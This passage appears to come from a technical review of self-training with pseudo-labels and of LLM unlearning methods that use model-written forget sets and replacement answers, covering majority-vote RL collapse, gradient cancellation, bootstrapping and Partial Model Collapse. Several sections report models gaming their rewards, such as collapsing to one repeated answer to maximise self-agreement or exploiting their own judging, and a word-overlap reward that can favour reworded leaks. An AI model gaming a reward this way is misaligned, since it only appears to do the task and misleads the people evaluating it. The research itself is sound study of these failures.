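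The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly competition-style problems. On this set, the model improved for about 400 to 600 steps and then got sharply worse, even though its reward suddenly rose. Its outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. When a model always gives the same answer, its answers agree perfectly, so it earns the highest possible reward without solving anything. An image classifier fails in the same way when it puts every image in one class. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

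He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall across several models and five rewards that a model can compute without outside information. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They tracked reward accuracy, the share of sampled answers for which the vote gave the same reward as the correct solution would have. It fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. By then, almost every answer was either rewarded for matching a wrong majority or correct but unrewarded. Versions of these models trained further on worked examples kept their reward accuracy longer, and the Qwen version's stayed above 80% throughout.

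He and colleagues combined the settings that had best stabilised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When the reward was instead the probability of the whole answer, answers became too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

The pattern extends beyond competition mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained by majority vote on science questions, its reward spiked and its performance then worsened. Of the combinations tested in the paper, only a mathematics-specialised model trained on mathematics stayed stable.

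Unlearning methods that use replacement answers usually train the model to imitate those answers directly, without reinforcement learning. A smaller experiment in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) is closer to these methods. A small model that reads images and text answered each question seven times. When enough answers agreed, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the consensus, then generated new labels and repeated the process. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to the model's answers being too similar to one another, so that the consensus mostly reflected its biases.

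### Training on wrong votes can still help

In the same study, He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem and picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer held more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on these problems with the majority-vote reward. In some early steps, one or two of the votes matched the correct answer. After 100 steps none did, and the model's agreement with itself was close to its maximum. Surprisingly, its scores still rose on two separate sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

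This shows that wrong labels do not always damage a model's general ability. In the same run, the model improved elsewhere but became consistently wrong on the 32 training problems, so the result is not evidence that it corrected the labels.

A smaller test by He and colleagues had a similar result. They trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two were favourable choices, because an earlier run had shown that the model's most confident answers to them were usually correct. In that earlier run, training on a problem changed whether the model's main answer to it was right for only three of the 25 problems. For the other 22, it strengthened the answer the model already preferred.

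*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for gains of this kind. Each training step adds up the gradients from every problem in a batch and applies the total to the same weights. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore have little effect unless many of them push the weights in the same direction.

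Suppose 64 of the 256 problems in a batch have wrong majorities, and each mistake pushes the weights a distance of 1. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes largely cancel and their combined length is only √64 = 8. If the directions are identical, the length is 64. Gradients from correct answers do have something in common. Wilson and colleagues measured an average alignment of about 0.02 between pairs of problems, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If these gradients also have length 1, their sum has length

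√(256 × (1 + 255 × 0.02)) ≈ 40

Unrelated mistakes would then be a fifth as large as the useful signal, while identical ones would outweigh it.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of sampled answers and compared the weight changes that different rewards would produce. On five models, rewards based on majority voting and rewards based on correct answers gave the same average direction, within measurement error. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random did not change the direction. When they instead reversed 20% by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the alignment with the correct direction fell to 0.29. When they reversed about 31% by the same rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

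Training runs partly supported this. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples alone would produce. Training with correct answers still did better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training.

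The cancellation argument is convincing for a single step, but 20 steps are weak evidence about a long run. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen3 model with majority votes on other data, and it collapsed after about 50 steps. Wilson and colleagues found that mistakes from successive steps had a little in common, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated mistakes would. They expect majority voting to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, or where training repeats the same problems until the mistakes add up.

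### Why some runs improve and others collapse

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Yu and colleagues found that narrow majorities are wrong especially often, so their method weights every sampled answer according to its frequency and discourages all the answers when very few agree. It raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for plain majority voting and 51.4% for training with correct answers. When they used only the majority answer but kept the other parts of the method, the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the model's starting score.

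He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, training for 600 steps each time. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a small set teaches the model isolated answers without shifting its general behaviour. The model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its original output probabilities as the one trained on 32. TOFU's forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 questions. The smallest is within the range that stayed stable, and the other two fall between the largest stable run and the smallest that collapsed, but the limits may be quite different when a model is trained to imitate target text.

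**Number of votes.** In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors caused by too few samples from errors in the model's underlying preference. Adding votes shrinks the first kind exponentially but does not remove the second. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a majority vote gives the wrong label 73% of the time with nine votes and about 95% of the time with 65. A wrong answer with a large majority also looks reliable, so Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting it generally requires outside information.

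**Exploration.** Some methods reward rare answers to keep a model from settling on one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it cannot overturn a wrong majority. Preventing collapse also takes more exploration once the model favors one answer. In the paper's model with ten possible answers, the required strength rises from 0.10 when all answers are equally likely to 0.28 when one holds half the probability. In a test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but made a single attempt less accurate.

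Liao and colleagues added an outside check to voting. A second language model turned each solution into a short Python program and ran it, and answers that the program confirmed received extra votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, where voting was less reliable, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500.

A model can sometimes usefully check its own work if the task is easy to verify. He et al. trained models on arithmetic puzzles that ask for an expression equal to a given number, and had each model judge its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped at first, as the model learned to exploit its own judging, but then recovered, and the model kept improving. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging instruction, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

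Researchers disagree about whether labels should change during training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to rewards that come from the current model and a single view of the data, and stabilises training by separating the reward from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues likewise proposed computing the votes once, before training. But Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen early model delivered far less of the useful update than fresh ones, despite being nearly as accurate. Freezing labels prevents them from drifting with the model, but also from benefiting from its progress. If a developer has a model write all its replacement answers before unlearning begins, those answers are frozen labels.

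*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a general trade-off in which a reward that depends less on independent evidence is more vulnerable to errors shared by many examples. The experiments support this, though mostly on mathematics and with models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

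### From pseudo-labels to unlearning

The parts of semi-supervised learning have rough counterparts in unlearning with self-authored targets.

| Semi-supervised learning | Unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled image or problem | Forget prompt, such as a question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace |
| Pseudo-label | The model's own replacement answer or refusal |
| True labels | Facts that someone outside the loop specifies, including what must go and what must stay |
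| Confidence threshold | Judge that accepts or rejects the replacement |

Some lessons from these experiments apply directly. Early mistakes are hard to undo, so a developer should check the model's first replacements before training on them. A judge with different weights and training data is more likely than a copy of the model to catch a mistake. The retain data in every batch should include facts that people have verified, such as Carmen Montenegro's genre.

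Arazo and colleagues' best remedy would backfire on forget prompts, as mixing in original data does, because the true answer to such a prompt is the fact to be removed. The outside information has to take another form, such as a list of details that no reply may reveal.

In image classification, a confident label is usually more likely to be right, but a model that confidently answers the birthplace question is leaking the fact. A plain confidence threshold would select that leak. Exploration wouldn't solve this either, since Hwang and Hwang's result implies that it leaves the leaked answer as the top answer. The judge has to measure whether the reply reveals the fact, which is harder than checking arithmetic because a reply can reveal a birthplace in many ways.

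Improvement on other benchmarks is a poor measure of success when particular items matter. The model that trained on 32 wrong votes got better at competition mathematics but answered all 32 problems incorrectly. A developer who wants better general reasoning might accept that result, but someone who asked a company to delete an address would not accept better average privacy if the model revealed that address more consistently.

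A mathematics model that collapses to the same final answer for every problem has failed, but a developer wants a model to give the same polite refusal to every forget prompt. That refusal becomes a failure when the model also gives it to other questions. The image classifiers had a penalty against putting everything in one class, which relied on knowing how common each class should be. A developer could similarly set an expected refusal rate for a mixed group of questions, but someone would have to choose that rate.

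Mistakes may also cancel less in unlearning than Wilson and colleagues found. Invented birthplaces for different authors would probably push the weights in different directions, so mistakes among them could partly cancel. Refusals, however, tend to use the same few sentences. If a judge wrongly accepts refusals to many harmless questions, those mistakes are more like the reversals that followed a shared rule than the random ones, and larger batches would not average them out.

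## Experiments in which the model writes the data to be forgotten

When a model writes its own forget set, the result depends on how well it can list what it knows. *Confess What You Know* (2026) studies forget sets that omit part of a model's knowledge or include things it never learned. It finds that training a model to forget information it never encountered needlessly changes its weights and substantially lowers its general usefulness. The paper proposes building the forget set by prompting the model to "confess" what it has memorised. This method came close to the paper's gold standard on several measures without access to the original training data.

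### Reveal-and-Release

The method that Xie and colleagues call Reveal-and-Release starts with a search for instructions that draw out the unwanted material. For a behaviour such as toxic language, the "reveal" stage works like this:

1. The developer supplies a large set of text openings. The search picks a candidate instruction, and the model continues the openings under that instruction.
2. A relevance score τ measures how strongly the continuations show the unwanted behaviour. A diversity score v measures how varied the forget set would be with these continuations added.
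3. A small neural network learns to predict each candidate's combined score, which steers the search towards promising instructions.
4. After a set number of tries, the continuations from the best instruction join the forget set, and the search begins again.

The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean:

score = 1 / (α/v + (1 − α)/τ)

Here α sets the relative weight of diversity. The diversity measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of distinct answers in a collection. Ten identical answers score 1, and ten answers with nothing in common score 10.

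The "release" stage uses low-rank add-ons to the weights, which the paper calls modules. Training a forget module on the collected text makes the model better at producing toxic language, so subtracting the module from the weights makes it worse. A retain module, trained on ordinary data, is then added to repair the damage, and the two steps alternate:

new weights = original − μ₀F₀ + λ₁R₁ − μ₁F₁ + …

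F and R are the forget and retain modules, and μ and λ are the amounts subtracted and added. Xie and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, took the highest score from an automatic toxicity classifier, and averaged these scores over prompts. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

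| Step | Toxicity on hard prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| Subtract 3 × first forget module | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Add 0.3 × retain module | 0.469 | 6.87 |
| Subtract 0.2 × second forget module | 0.305 | 7.55 |

A model that forgot with external data, the toxic text in an existing dataset, had a toxicity of 0.448 and a perplexity of 10.41. Comparing this with the self-generated version favours the self-generated data, because the external version had only one subtraction and no retain module. A fairer test used one subtraction for both and adjusted its size to make toxicity similar. Perplexity was then 7.81 with self-generated data and 10.40 with external data, so the model's own text did less damage. The advantage shrank when the model continued openings from a different dataset, which gave a perplexity of 9.62. The choice of openings, which came from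 people, seems to have mattered at least as much as who wrote the continuations.

The external-data model's toxicity is 0.448 in one comparison and 0.325 in the other, which is hard to reconcile with its nearly identical perplexity in both. If the lower figure is right, the self-generated data hardly improved forgetting, and their main benefit was more fluent text.

The table also shows that the retain module brought back part of the toxicity. The effect was larger when Xie and colleagues tried to remove the ability to pick out people's names in a text. Three subtractions lowered the model's score on this task from 0.537 to 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a module trained only to find organisations, concepts, places and dates raised it to 0.321. Much of the ability had apparently survived, or was easy to relearn. A final small subtraction lowered the score to 0.143.

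The model writes the continuations, but the researchers use an external measure to score their relevance. Automatic classifiers can score toxicity, and for programming, another skill the researchers removed, test cases show whether the code works. Xie and colleagues call having such a measure a mild assumption, since any developer needs one to evaluate the result anyway. But if the same classifier is used to select the data and evaluate the result, an insult it misses can be left out of the forget set and also go uncounted in the final score.

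Private facts are harder to score than styles or skills. A topic classifier could recognise a sentence about Al-Kuwaiti, but only a judge who already knew his birthplace could tell whether the model had recalled it or made it up. All three of the paper's experiments removed a style or a skill, so they don't show whether a model can list everything it has learned about a person.

The search for variety had limited success too. In three rounds on toxicity, the winning instructions were slightly different wordings of the same request for a "toxic and insulting" response, so most of the variety in the nearly 90,000 examples must have come from the openings.

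### Textbooks written by the model

Zhu and colleagues gave the model more structure and no openings. The model lists ten subdomains of the chosen domain, writes 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four audiences, from primary school to PhD, and expands every point into five textbook chapters. The method keeps the 20,000 longest sentences from the resulting 4,000 chapters.

The outline made the text more varied. When the researchers removed all the intermediate steps, their combined score for forgetting and general ability fell from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter, but barely changed for computer security. A broad outline also brings in harmless material, such as a passage in the biosecurity set explaining that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures.

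The researchers used forget sets written by GPT-4o-mini, and also had Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B write forget sets for themselves and for each other. They used the same unlearning method throughout and tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Writer of the forget set | Mistral's accuracy after unlearning | Llama 3's accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
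| None (original model) | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 | 49.4% | 53.1% |

Mistral forgot more with the set it wrote itself than with GPT-4o-mini's, and its general abilities suffered less. Llama 3 did worse with its own set than with either of the other two sets. For Harry Potter, it made little difference which model wrote the set, and every combination ended between 24% and 27%.

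Llama 3's biosecurity text was the weakest forget set for both models, including Llama 3 itself. This suggests that the quality of the text mattered more than how well it matched the model's own knowledge. Llama 3 may have written cautiously about biosecurity because of its safety training. That would explain why its Harry Potter text worked well, but the paper does not test this explanation.

Model-written text can also be a better forget set than the original. When another unlearning method used excerpts from the Harry Potter novels, Llama 3 scored 37% on a quiz about the books, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75% to 21%. With the GPT-4o-mini textbook, it scored 26% on the quiz and 73% on mathematics. A model can apparently write useful forget data without reproducing the source, at least for a broad and well-documented subject. However, an average score on a multiple-choice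 quiz is weak evidence of whether the model has forgotten a particular fact.

### Suppressing an answer and its paraphrases

A model can retain knowledge even when the forget set is correct. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small Llama model forget 20 of the TOFU authors. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates on answers the model has already become unlikely to give. One of the 20 was Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who in the training data writes in English to reach a global audience. When asked after unlearning which language Hsiao writes in, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

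The model's reply still stated the fact, in five words, although the automatic scores suggested that the forgetting had succeeded. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between the model's reply and that answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. A third measure, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, had fallen from 0.63 to 0.34.

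Li and colleagues call the cause the squeezing effect. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one answer raises others, and the answers that gain most are those the model already favours. To see why, treat each complete answer as a single option with its own score. One small step of gradient ascent against answer y changes the scores as follows:

- the score of y falls by η(1 − p(y))
- the score of every other answer v rises by η p(v)

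where η is the step size. A paraphrase with four times the probability of "I don't know" gets four times the boost. Suppose the original answer starts at 0.90, the paraphrase at 0.08 and "I don't know" at 0.02. If small steps continue until the original answer reaches 0.06, the paraphrase rises to about 0.91 and "I don't know" stays below 0.03. The earlier filter example kept those two answers at four to one, but gradient ascent widens the gap to about 35 to one.

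Real answers share tokens and weights, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Li and colleagues tested the mechanism by sampling answers from the original model and sorting them by probability. A judge model rated the most probable answers as closest in meaning to the facts to be forgotten. During training, both plain gradient ascent and NPO at first made these answers more probable. Gradient ascent later broke the model, which answered every question with "always always always". With NPO, the model stayed fluent, but the paraphrases remained probable.

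The remedy, called bootstrapping after Yarowsky's work on word meanings, treats the model's confident outputs as further material to forget. Yarowsky's program reinforced its own labels, whereas this method suppresses the model's outputs. At each position in the unwanted answer, one version lowers the probability of a mixture of the original token and the tokens currently most likely under the model. The other version samples up to five complete answers from the current model and adds them to the forget set. Because it draws new samples throughout training, it can suppress a paraphrase that became probable only after training had suppressed the original answer.

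Training on unfiltered samples changes nothing on average, so the self-written answers help only if the method over-represents the confident ones, for example by sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens. The token version has a similar limit, because when the selected tokens hold nearly all the probability, its update points in the same direction as that of ordinary gradient ascent but is smaller.

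The method helped, mostly when there was little to forget. The table gives an 8-billion-parameter model's combined score for forgetting and general usefulness. The reference is a model retrained without the authors.

| Share of TOFU authors to forget | NPO | Bootstrapping with complete answers | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

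On WMDP, NPO and bootstrapping both reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to near chance. The bootstrapped model scored 54% on a general knowledge test, compared with 44% for the NPO model. The paper also reports better ratings from a judge model, but these are difficult to interpret because the judge's printed instructions assign a 5 to an answer with identical meaning, while the paper treats a high rating as successful forgetting.

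These experiments are evidence against a blanket warning about self-authored targets. Training a model to suppress text it wrote makes it less confident in its own outputs, the reverse of confirmation bias. The model's samples also show which paraphrases have become probable during training, and a list written by people would be unlikely to include them all.

The model can also suppress too much. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, bootstrapping reduced the score for knowledge of the books to zero, but a model retrained without them still scored 0.30. On material that should have been kept, the bootstrapped model scored 0.39 and the retrained model 0.69. Replies can be wrong or garbled too. One bootstrapped model answered the question about Hsiao with "Her works are predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect", which replaces the fact with a falsehood. The version that samples complete answers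 produced a long, barely grammatical sentence that named no language.

### Self-written questions return to the same passages

Bootstrapping starts with a question someone has already chosen. When the model also has to choose the questions, its choices are uneven. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had models write thousands of questions and requests about three document collections: a research paper, a set of clinical records and a larger set of research papers. A separate model marked the passages that supported each answer.

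Coverage grew quickly and then levelled off. After 4,000 requests on the single paper and 65,000 on each of the others, between 6% and 25% of the text had never supported an answer. Much of the remaining text had supported answers five or more times.

Varying the prompts helped less than one might expect. The researchers used five types, including factual questions, summaries and creative tasks. On average, any two types shared 55% to 68% of the passages that either had used on the single paper, and about 39% to 46% on the larger collections. Layout also influenced the questions. When the researchers put a banner above an inconspicuous paragraph to label it the most important passage, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25% to 36%. Some questions had no basis in the document, including 13% of those the smaller of two Qwen models wrote about the single paper.

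These models could consult the document, whereas a model asked what it remembers about Al-Kuwaiti has only its memory, so its coverage may well be worse. Alimaskina and colleagues didn't study unlearning, however, and recall could be biased in other ways. For example, a model might mostly mention the prizes and best-known books that the training data repeated most often, and seldom mention a former address.

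Giving the model less choice about what to ask reduced the bias. When the researchers inserted fragments of web-page code into the documents, 53–85% of the questions were about the fragments, depending on the collection. Asking for four different questions at once lowered this to 32–75%, and assigning each question a particular sentence lowered it to 17–53%. A developer could do something similar in unlearning by giving the model a list of topics, such as family, schooling and places of residence. This would help with neglected topics, but only if someone thought to list them.

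### Choosing what belongs in the forget set

Several recent papers treat the choice of forget set as a research problem. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that the ideal forget set includes paraphrases of the unwanted text and statements that follow from it, even if the training data never contained them. Its method has a model generate variants until the set's variety, measured from numerical representations of the texts, stops growing. Alimaskina's results suggest caution about that stopping rule, because variety can level off either when the set is complete or when the model keeps returning to the content most salient to it.

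A forget set can also contain every statement of a fact and still leave the model able to infer it. Suppose a model forgets Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace but remembers that he was born in the hospital where his mother worked, and that the hospital is in Kuwait City. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for such chains by building a graph of related facts and keeping in it only those the model is confident about. Removing selected supporting facts produced much deeper forgetting than removing only the target. The confidence filter focuses the removal on what the model knows, but it depends on facts extracted from texts outside the model. A model asked only to describe Al-Kuwaiti might never mention the hospital.

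Jha and colleagues came close to testing whether a complete list would solve the problem, using songs and books that models can recite. They asked for 50 works from a collection of more than 4,600 to be suppressed and the rest to be preserved. In one condition, the forget set consisted of the same passages later used in the test. Across six models, this eliminated 99% of the passages that the models had been able to reproduce from the works to be suppressed, but also 86% of those from the works to be preserved. The researchers suspect that songs and books share so much language that suppressing one work disturbs others.

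Forget sets found by searching training data were no more selective, and their effect depended on the unlearning method. With the same sets, one method removed 10.5% of the requested passages, while another removed 98% of them but also 84% of the passages to be kept. A result for a self-written forget set may therefore hold only for the unlearning method used with it. For example, Llama 3's poor biosecurity text might have worked better or worse with a different method.

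### What the model does not volunteer

Researchers commonly check that a model produces something before training it to forget it, so that they don't target things it never knew. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, did this for outdated programming functions, which code models still recommend after libraries have replaced them. They began with 145 pairs of old and new functions and thousands of real programs in which the new function belonged. Each model completed each program five times, and the researchers kept the program for that model only if at least one completion used the old function. This left 81 of the 145 pairs for Qwen2.5-Coder.

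This check keeps the forget set relevant, but five samples can easily miss a rare behaviour. If a model uses an outdated function in 5% of its completions of a program, there is a 77% chance that none of five completions contains it. The study then excludes that program, as it would if the model had never learned the function.

Liu and colleagues split the surviving cases in half, trained on one half and used the other to test whether forgetting carried over to new programs. This is a sensible test of generalisation, but both halves contain only cases that passed the same check. The 64 discarded pairs are in neither half, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model retains them.

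When a developer asks a model what it knows about a person and uses the replies to write both the training data and the test, the test can miss the same facts as the training data. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every 1,000 replies. There is a 61% chance that it will not appear in 500 replies collected for training. Collecting another 500 for the test doesn't reliably reveal the omission, because there is a 37% chance that the fact will appear in neither set. If the developer uses the same 500 replies for both purposes, any fact missing from those replies will be missing from both the training data and the test.

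Drawing more samples helps with facts that rarely appear in the model's output, but does little for facts the model withholds under every prompt the developer tries. A model trained to protect privacy might withhold a home address in this way. Its refusals can also end up in the forget set. Gradient ascent would then make the model less likely to refuse without removing the address, so the model would be more likely to disclose it.

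Checking for omissions therefore requires questions from a source other than the model's replies. This is easy with TOFU because the developer has all 20 questions and answers about each author and can count how many of the facts the model listed. For a real person, the requester could write test questions about the details that matter most to them, and the developer could keep those questions out of the prompts used to build the forget set.

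## Experiments in which the model supplies the replacement answer

Even a complete forget set doesn't specify what the model should say when someone asks where Al-Kuwaiti was born. Some methods also have the model supply that answer. Partial Model Collapse samples several answers and trains on the one least like the original, while self-distillation trains the model to match a copy that withholds the fact.

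### Partial Model Collapse

Partial Model Collapse, which Scholten and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tries to confine model collapse to the forget questions. Each training step works like this:

1. The current model writes several answers to each forget question, between 1 and 20 in the experiments.
2. A reward scores each answer by how little it overlaps with the model's answer before unlearning.
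3. The model trains on the highest-scoring answer. If several tie, the method takes the one drawn first, which slightly favours likely answers.
4. The model also trains on correct answers to retain questions, with weight λ.

The next step draws new samples from the updated model.

The method came from a lemma about a model that is just a list of answer probabilities. Suppose a developer has approved examples of some answers and none of the others. In each round, the developer fits a new list to the approved examples and n samples from the current list. Under the lemma, every answer without approved examples eventually falls to probability zero. Approved answers are in the data every round, but any other answer can be missing from the samples by chance, and its probability then stays at zero.

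A companion theorem removes the sampling noise. If the approved examples have α times the weight of the model's own samples, an unapproved answer that starts with probability p₀ has, after t rounds, the probability

p₀ / (1 + α)ᵗ

With equal weights, an exact leak that starts at 0.90 halves in every round and is below 0.1% after ten.

A developer can't apply this directly to a language model, because it requires approved answers to the forget question itself. The method uses the reward instead, and the main theorem covers that case. Let r(x) be the reward of answer x, and r* the highest possible reward. For every forget question, the average of e^r(x) approaches e^r* and its variance approaches zero, so in the limit only answers with the highest reward remain.

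This extends Ferbach and colleagues' theorem on filtered self-training and keeps its conditions. It also assumes that no question is in both the forget set and the retain set, and that the model can change its answers to one question without affecting any other. Training on the forget set and training on the retain set then separate completely. A real network uses the same weights for every question, and the separation was imperfect in the experiments. General usefulness dropped in the epoch when the answers to the forget questions collapsed, then quickly recovered.

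The top-scoring reply takes over faster when more samples are drawn per round. Suppose "I don't know" starts with a probability of 2% and scores higher than every other reply. Ten samples then have an 18% chance of including it. If the model fits its targets exactly, the reply's probability rises to 18% after one round, 87% after two and nearly 100% after three. With a single sample, there are no alternatives to select from, so the probability stays at 2% on average.

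Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model behaved roughly as this suggests. It needed at least ten samples per question to settle on top-scoring replies, and with ten it took eight epochs. Llama-3.2-3B collapsed even with one sample per question, though later. The reward could not have caused that collapse, so repeated training on the model's own samples must have had an effect that the theorem leaves out.

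### Results on TOFU

Scholten and colleagues trained three models on all 200 TOFU authors and then tried to remove the 400 questions about 20 of them. They compared Partial Model Collapse with six other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and fine-tuning on "I don't know". They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and, for the two smaller models, repeated every combination five times. Partial Model Collapse gave the best trade-offs between forgetting and usefulness on all three models. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly changed little. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, Llama fell from 60.4% to 59.2% and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 71.5% to 69.3%.

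The researchers ran the sampling and prefilling tests on Llama. The model trained to say "I don't know" leaked little under sampling, but it leaked heavily on most questions when its reply had to begin with "The answer is:". Another method, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, leaked a few complete answers under sampling alone. After Partial Model Collapse, replies to nearly all the questions had no overlap with the true answers in either test.

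That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because Llama typically ended up giving empty answers to forget questions. The model in this test had the same settings as one that reached the maximum reward within two epochs, so it probably gave empty answers too. An empty answer has no overlap with any text, whether or not the network still holds the fact.

In other runs the replies drifted towards invented facts, gibberish or refusals such as "There is no public information". The reward did not target any of these in particular, and which one a developer gets depends on the model and the settings.

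Two further tests show an advantage of not training against the true answer. NPO made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, by 0.12 on average, whereas Partial Model Collapse made them neither more nor less likely. The researchers also turned 84 of the questions into multiple-choice form. After NPO, the correct option was often the least probable, so an attacker could recover it by choosing the option the model rated lowest. This pattern did not appear after Partial Model Collapse. However, the test checked only whether the correct option was the least probable, so a model could pass while still rating it highest.

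Scholten and colleagues left relearning and adversarial attacks to future work. They therefore showed that the method removes answers from the model's output, which was their goal, but not that it removes the knowledge from the weights.

### What a word-overlap reward misses

The reward is 1 minus a score called ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the original answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original answer. For example, suppose the original answer is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", which has nine words if the hyphenated name counts as one. Some possible replies would score as follows.

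| Reply | Reveals the birthplace | Shared words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Cairo, Egypt." | No | 6 of 9 | 0.33 |
| "I cannot say where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born." | No | 5 of 9 | 0.44 |
| "His birthplace is the capital of Kuwait." | Yes | 1 of 9 | 0.89 |
| "The capital of the emirate between Iraq and Saudi Arabia." | Yes | 0 of 9 | 1.00 |
| No text | No | 0 of 9 | 1.00 |

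Both leaks score higher than the refusal, because the refusal repeats the question. The last leak earns the maximum score, so the theorem would allow training to converge on it. Whether training finds such a leak depends on how often the model writes one. A model that has memorised TOFU's fixed sentences may seldom do so, while one that learned a celebrity's birthplace from thousands of differently worded pages is more likely to write such a leak.

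The evaluation could easily miss the problem because it also uses ROUGE-L, against TOFU's true answers. Before unlearning, Llama's answers already overlapped with the true ones by 95%, so the training reward and the test score are nearly the same measurement. A reworded leak missed by one will usually be missed by the other. The overlap also means that the method still uses the secret to choose the targets, through the model's memorized answers, even though it keeps the secret out of the training loss.

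Scholten and colleagues discuss the opposite error, in which a reply shares many words with the true answer but reveals nothing. They tried a second reward that favours the sample that differs most from the others. It preserved more usefulness, and they found that the facts were gone when they read the resulting answers. They note that a proper check would need a judge model.

Another experiment restarted the process when it settled on poorly scoring replies, using the partly unlearned model's answers as the new reference. This could trigger another collapse and improve the forgetting score. But after a restart, replies are no longer compared with the original leak. If the model has settled on "The details are not available", the leaked answer "Kuwait City, Kuwait" would be very different from the new reference and earn a high reward.

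### Matching a copy that withholds the fact

Self-distillation gives the model much more detailed targets than one chosen answer. In the usual form, the student writes an answer y to question x, and both copies give probabilities for every next token along that answer. With c as the teacher's extra instruction, the loss is

average over t of KL( teacher(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

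where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over all tokens v. It is zero when the two copies agree. Retain questions use the same loss with a different instruction or none. The methods differ mainly in which text they compare the copies on, and in what they do to the teacher's probabilities first.

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) compares the teacher and student copies of the model only on the first token of the reply. The teacher has an instruction to act as though it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's raw scores for the 1,000 first tokens the teacher scores highest, using a loss that measures the difference between scores instead of KL. The developer supplies questions but no answers. Training on 100 questions (1,319 tokens) reduced Llama-3.2-3B's overlap with the correct answers to MUSE's Harry Potter questions from 32.1% to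 4.3%, and barely changed its MMLU score.

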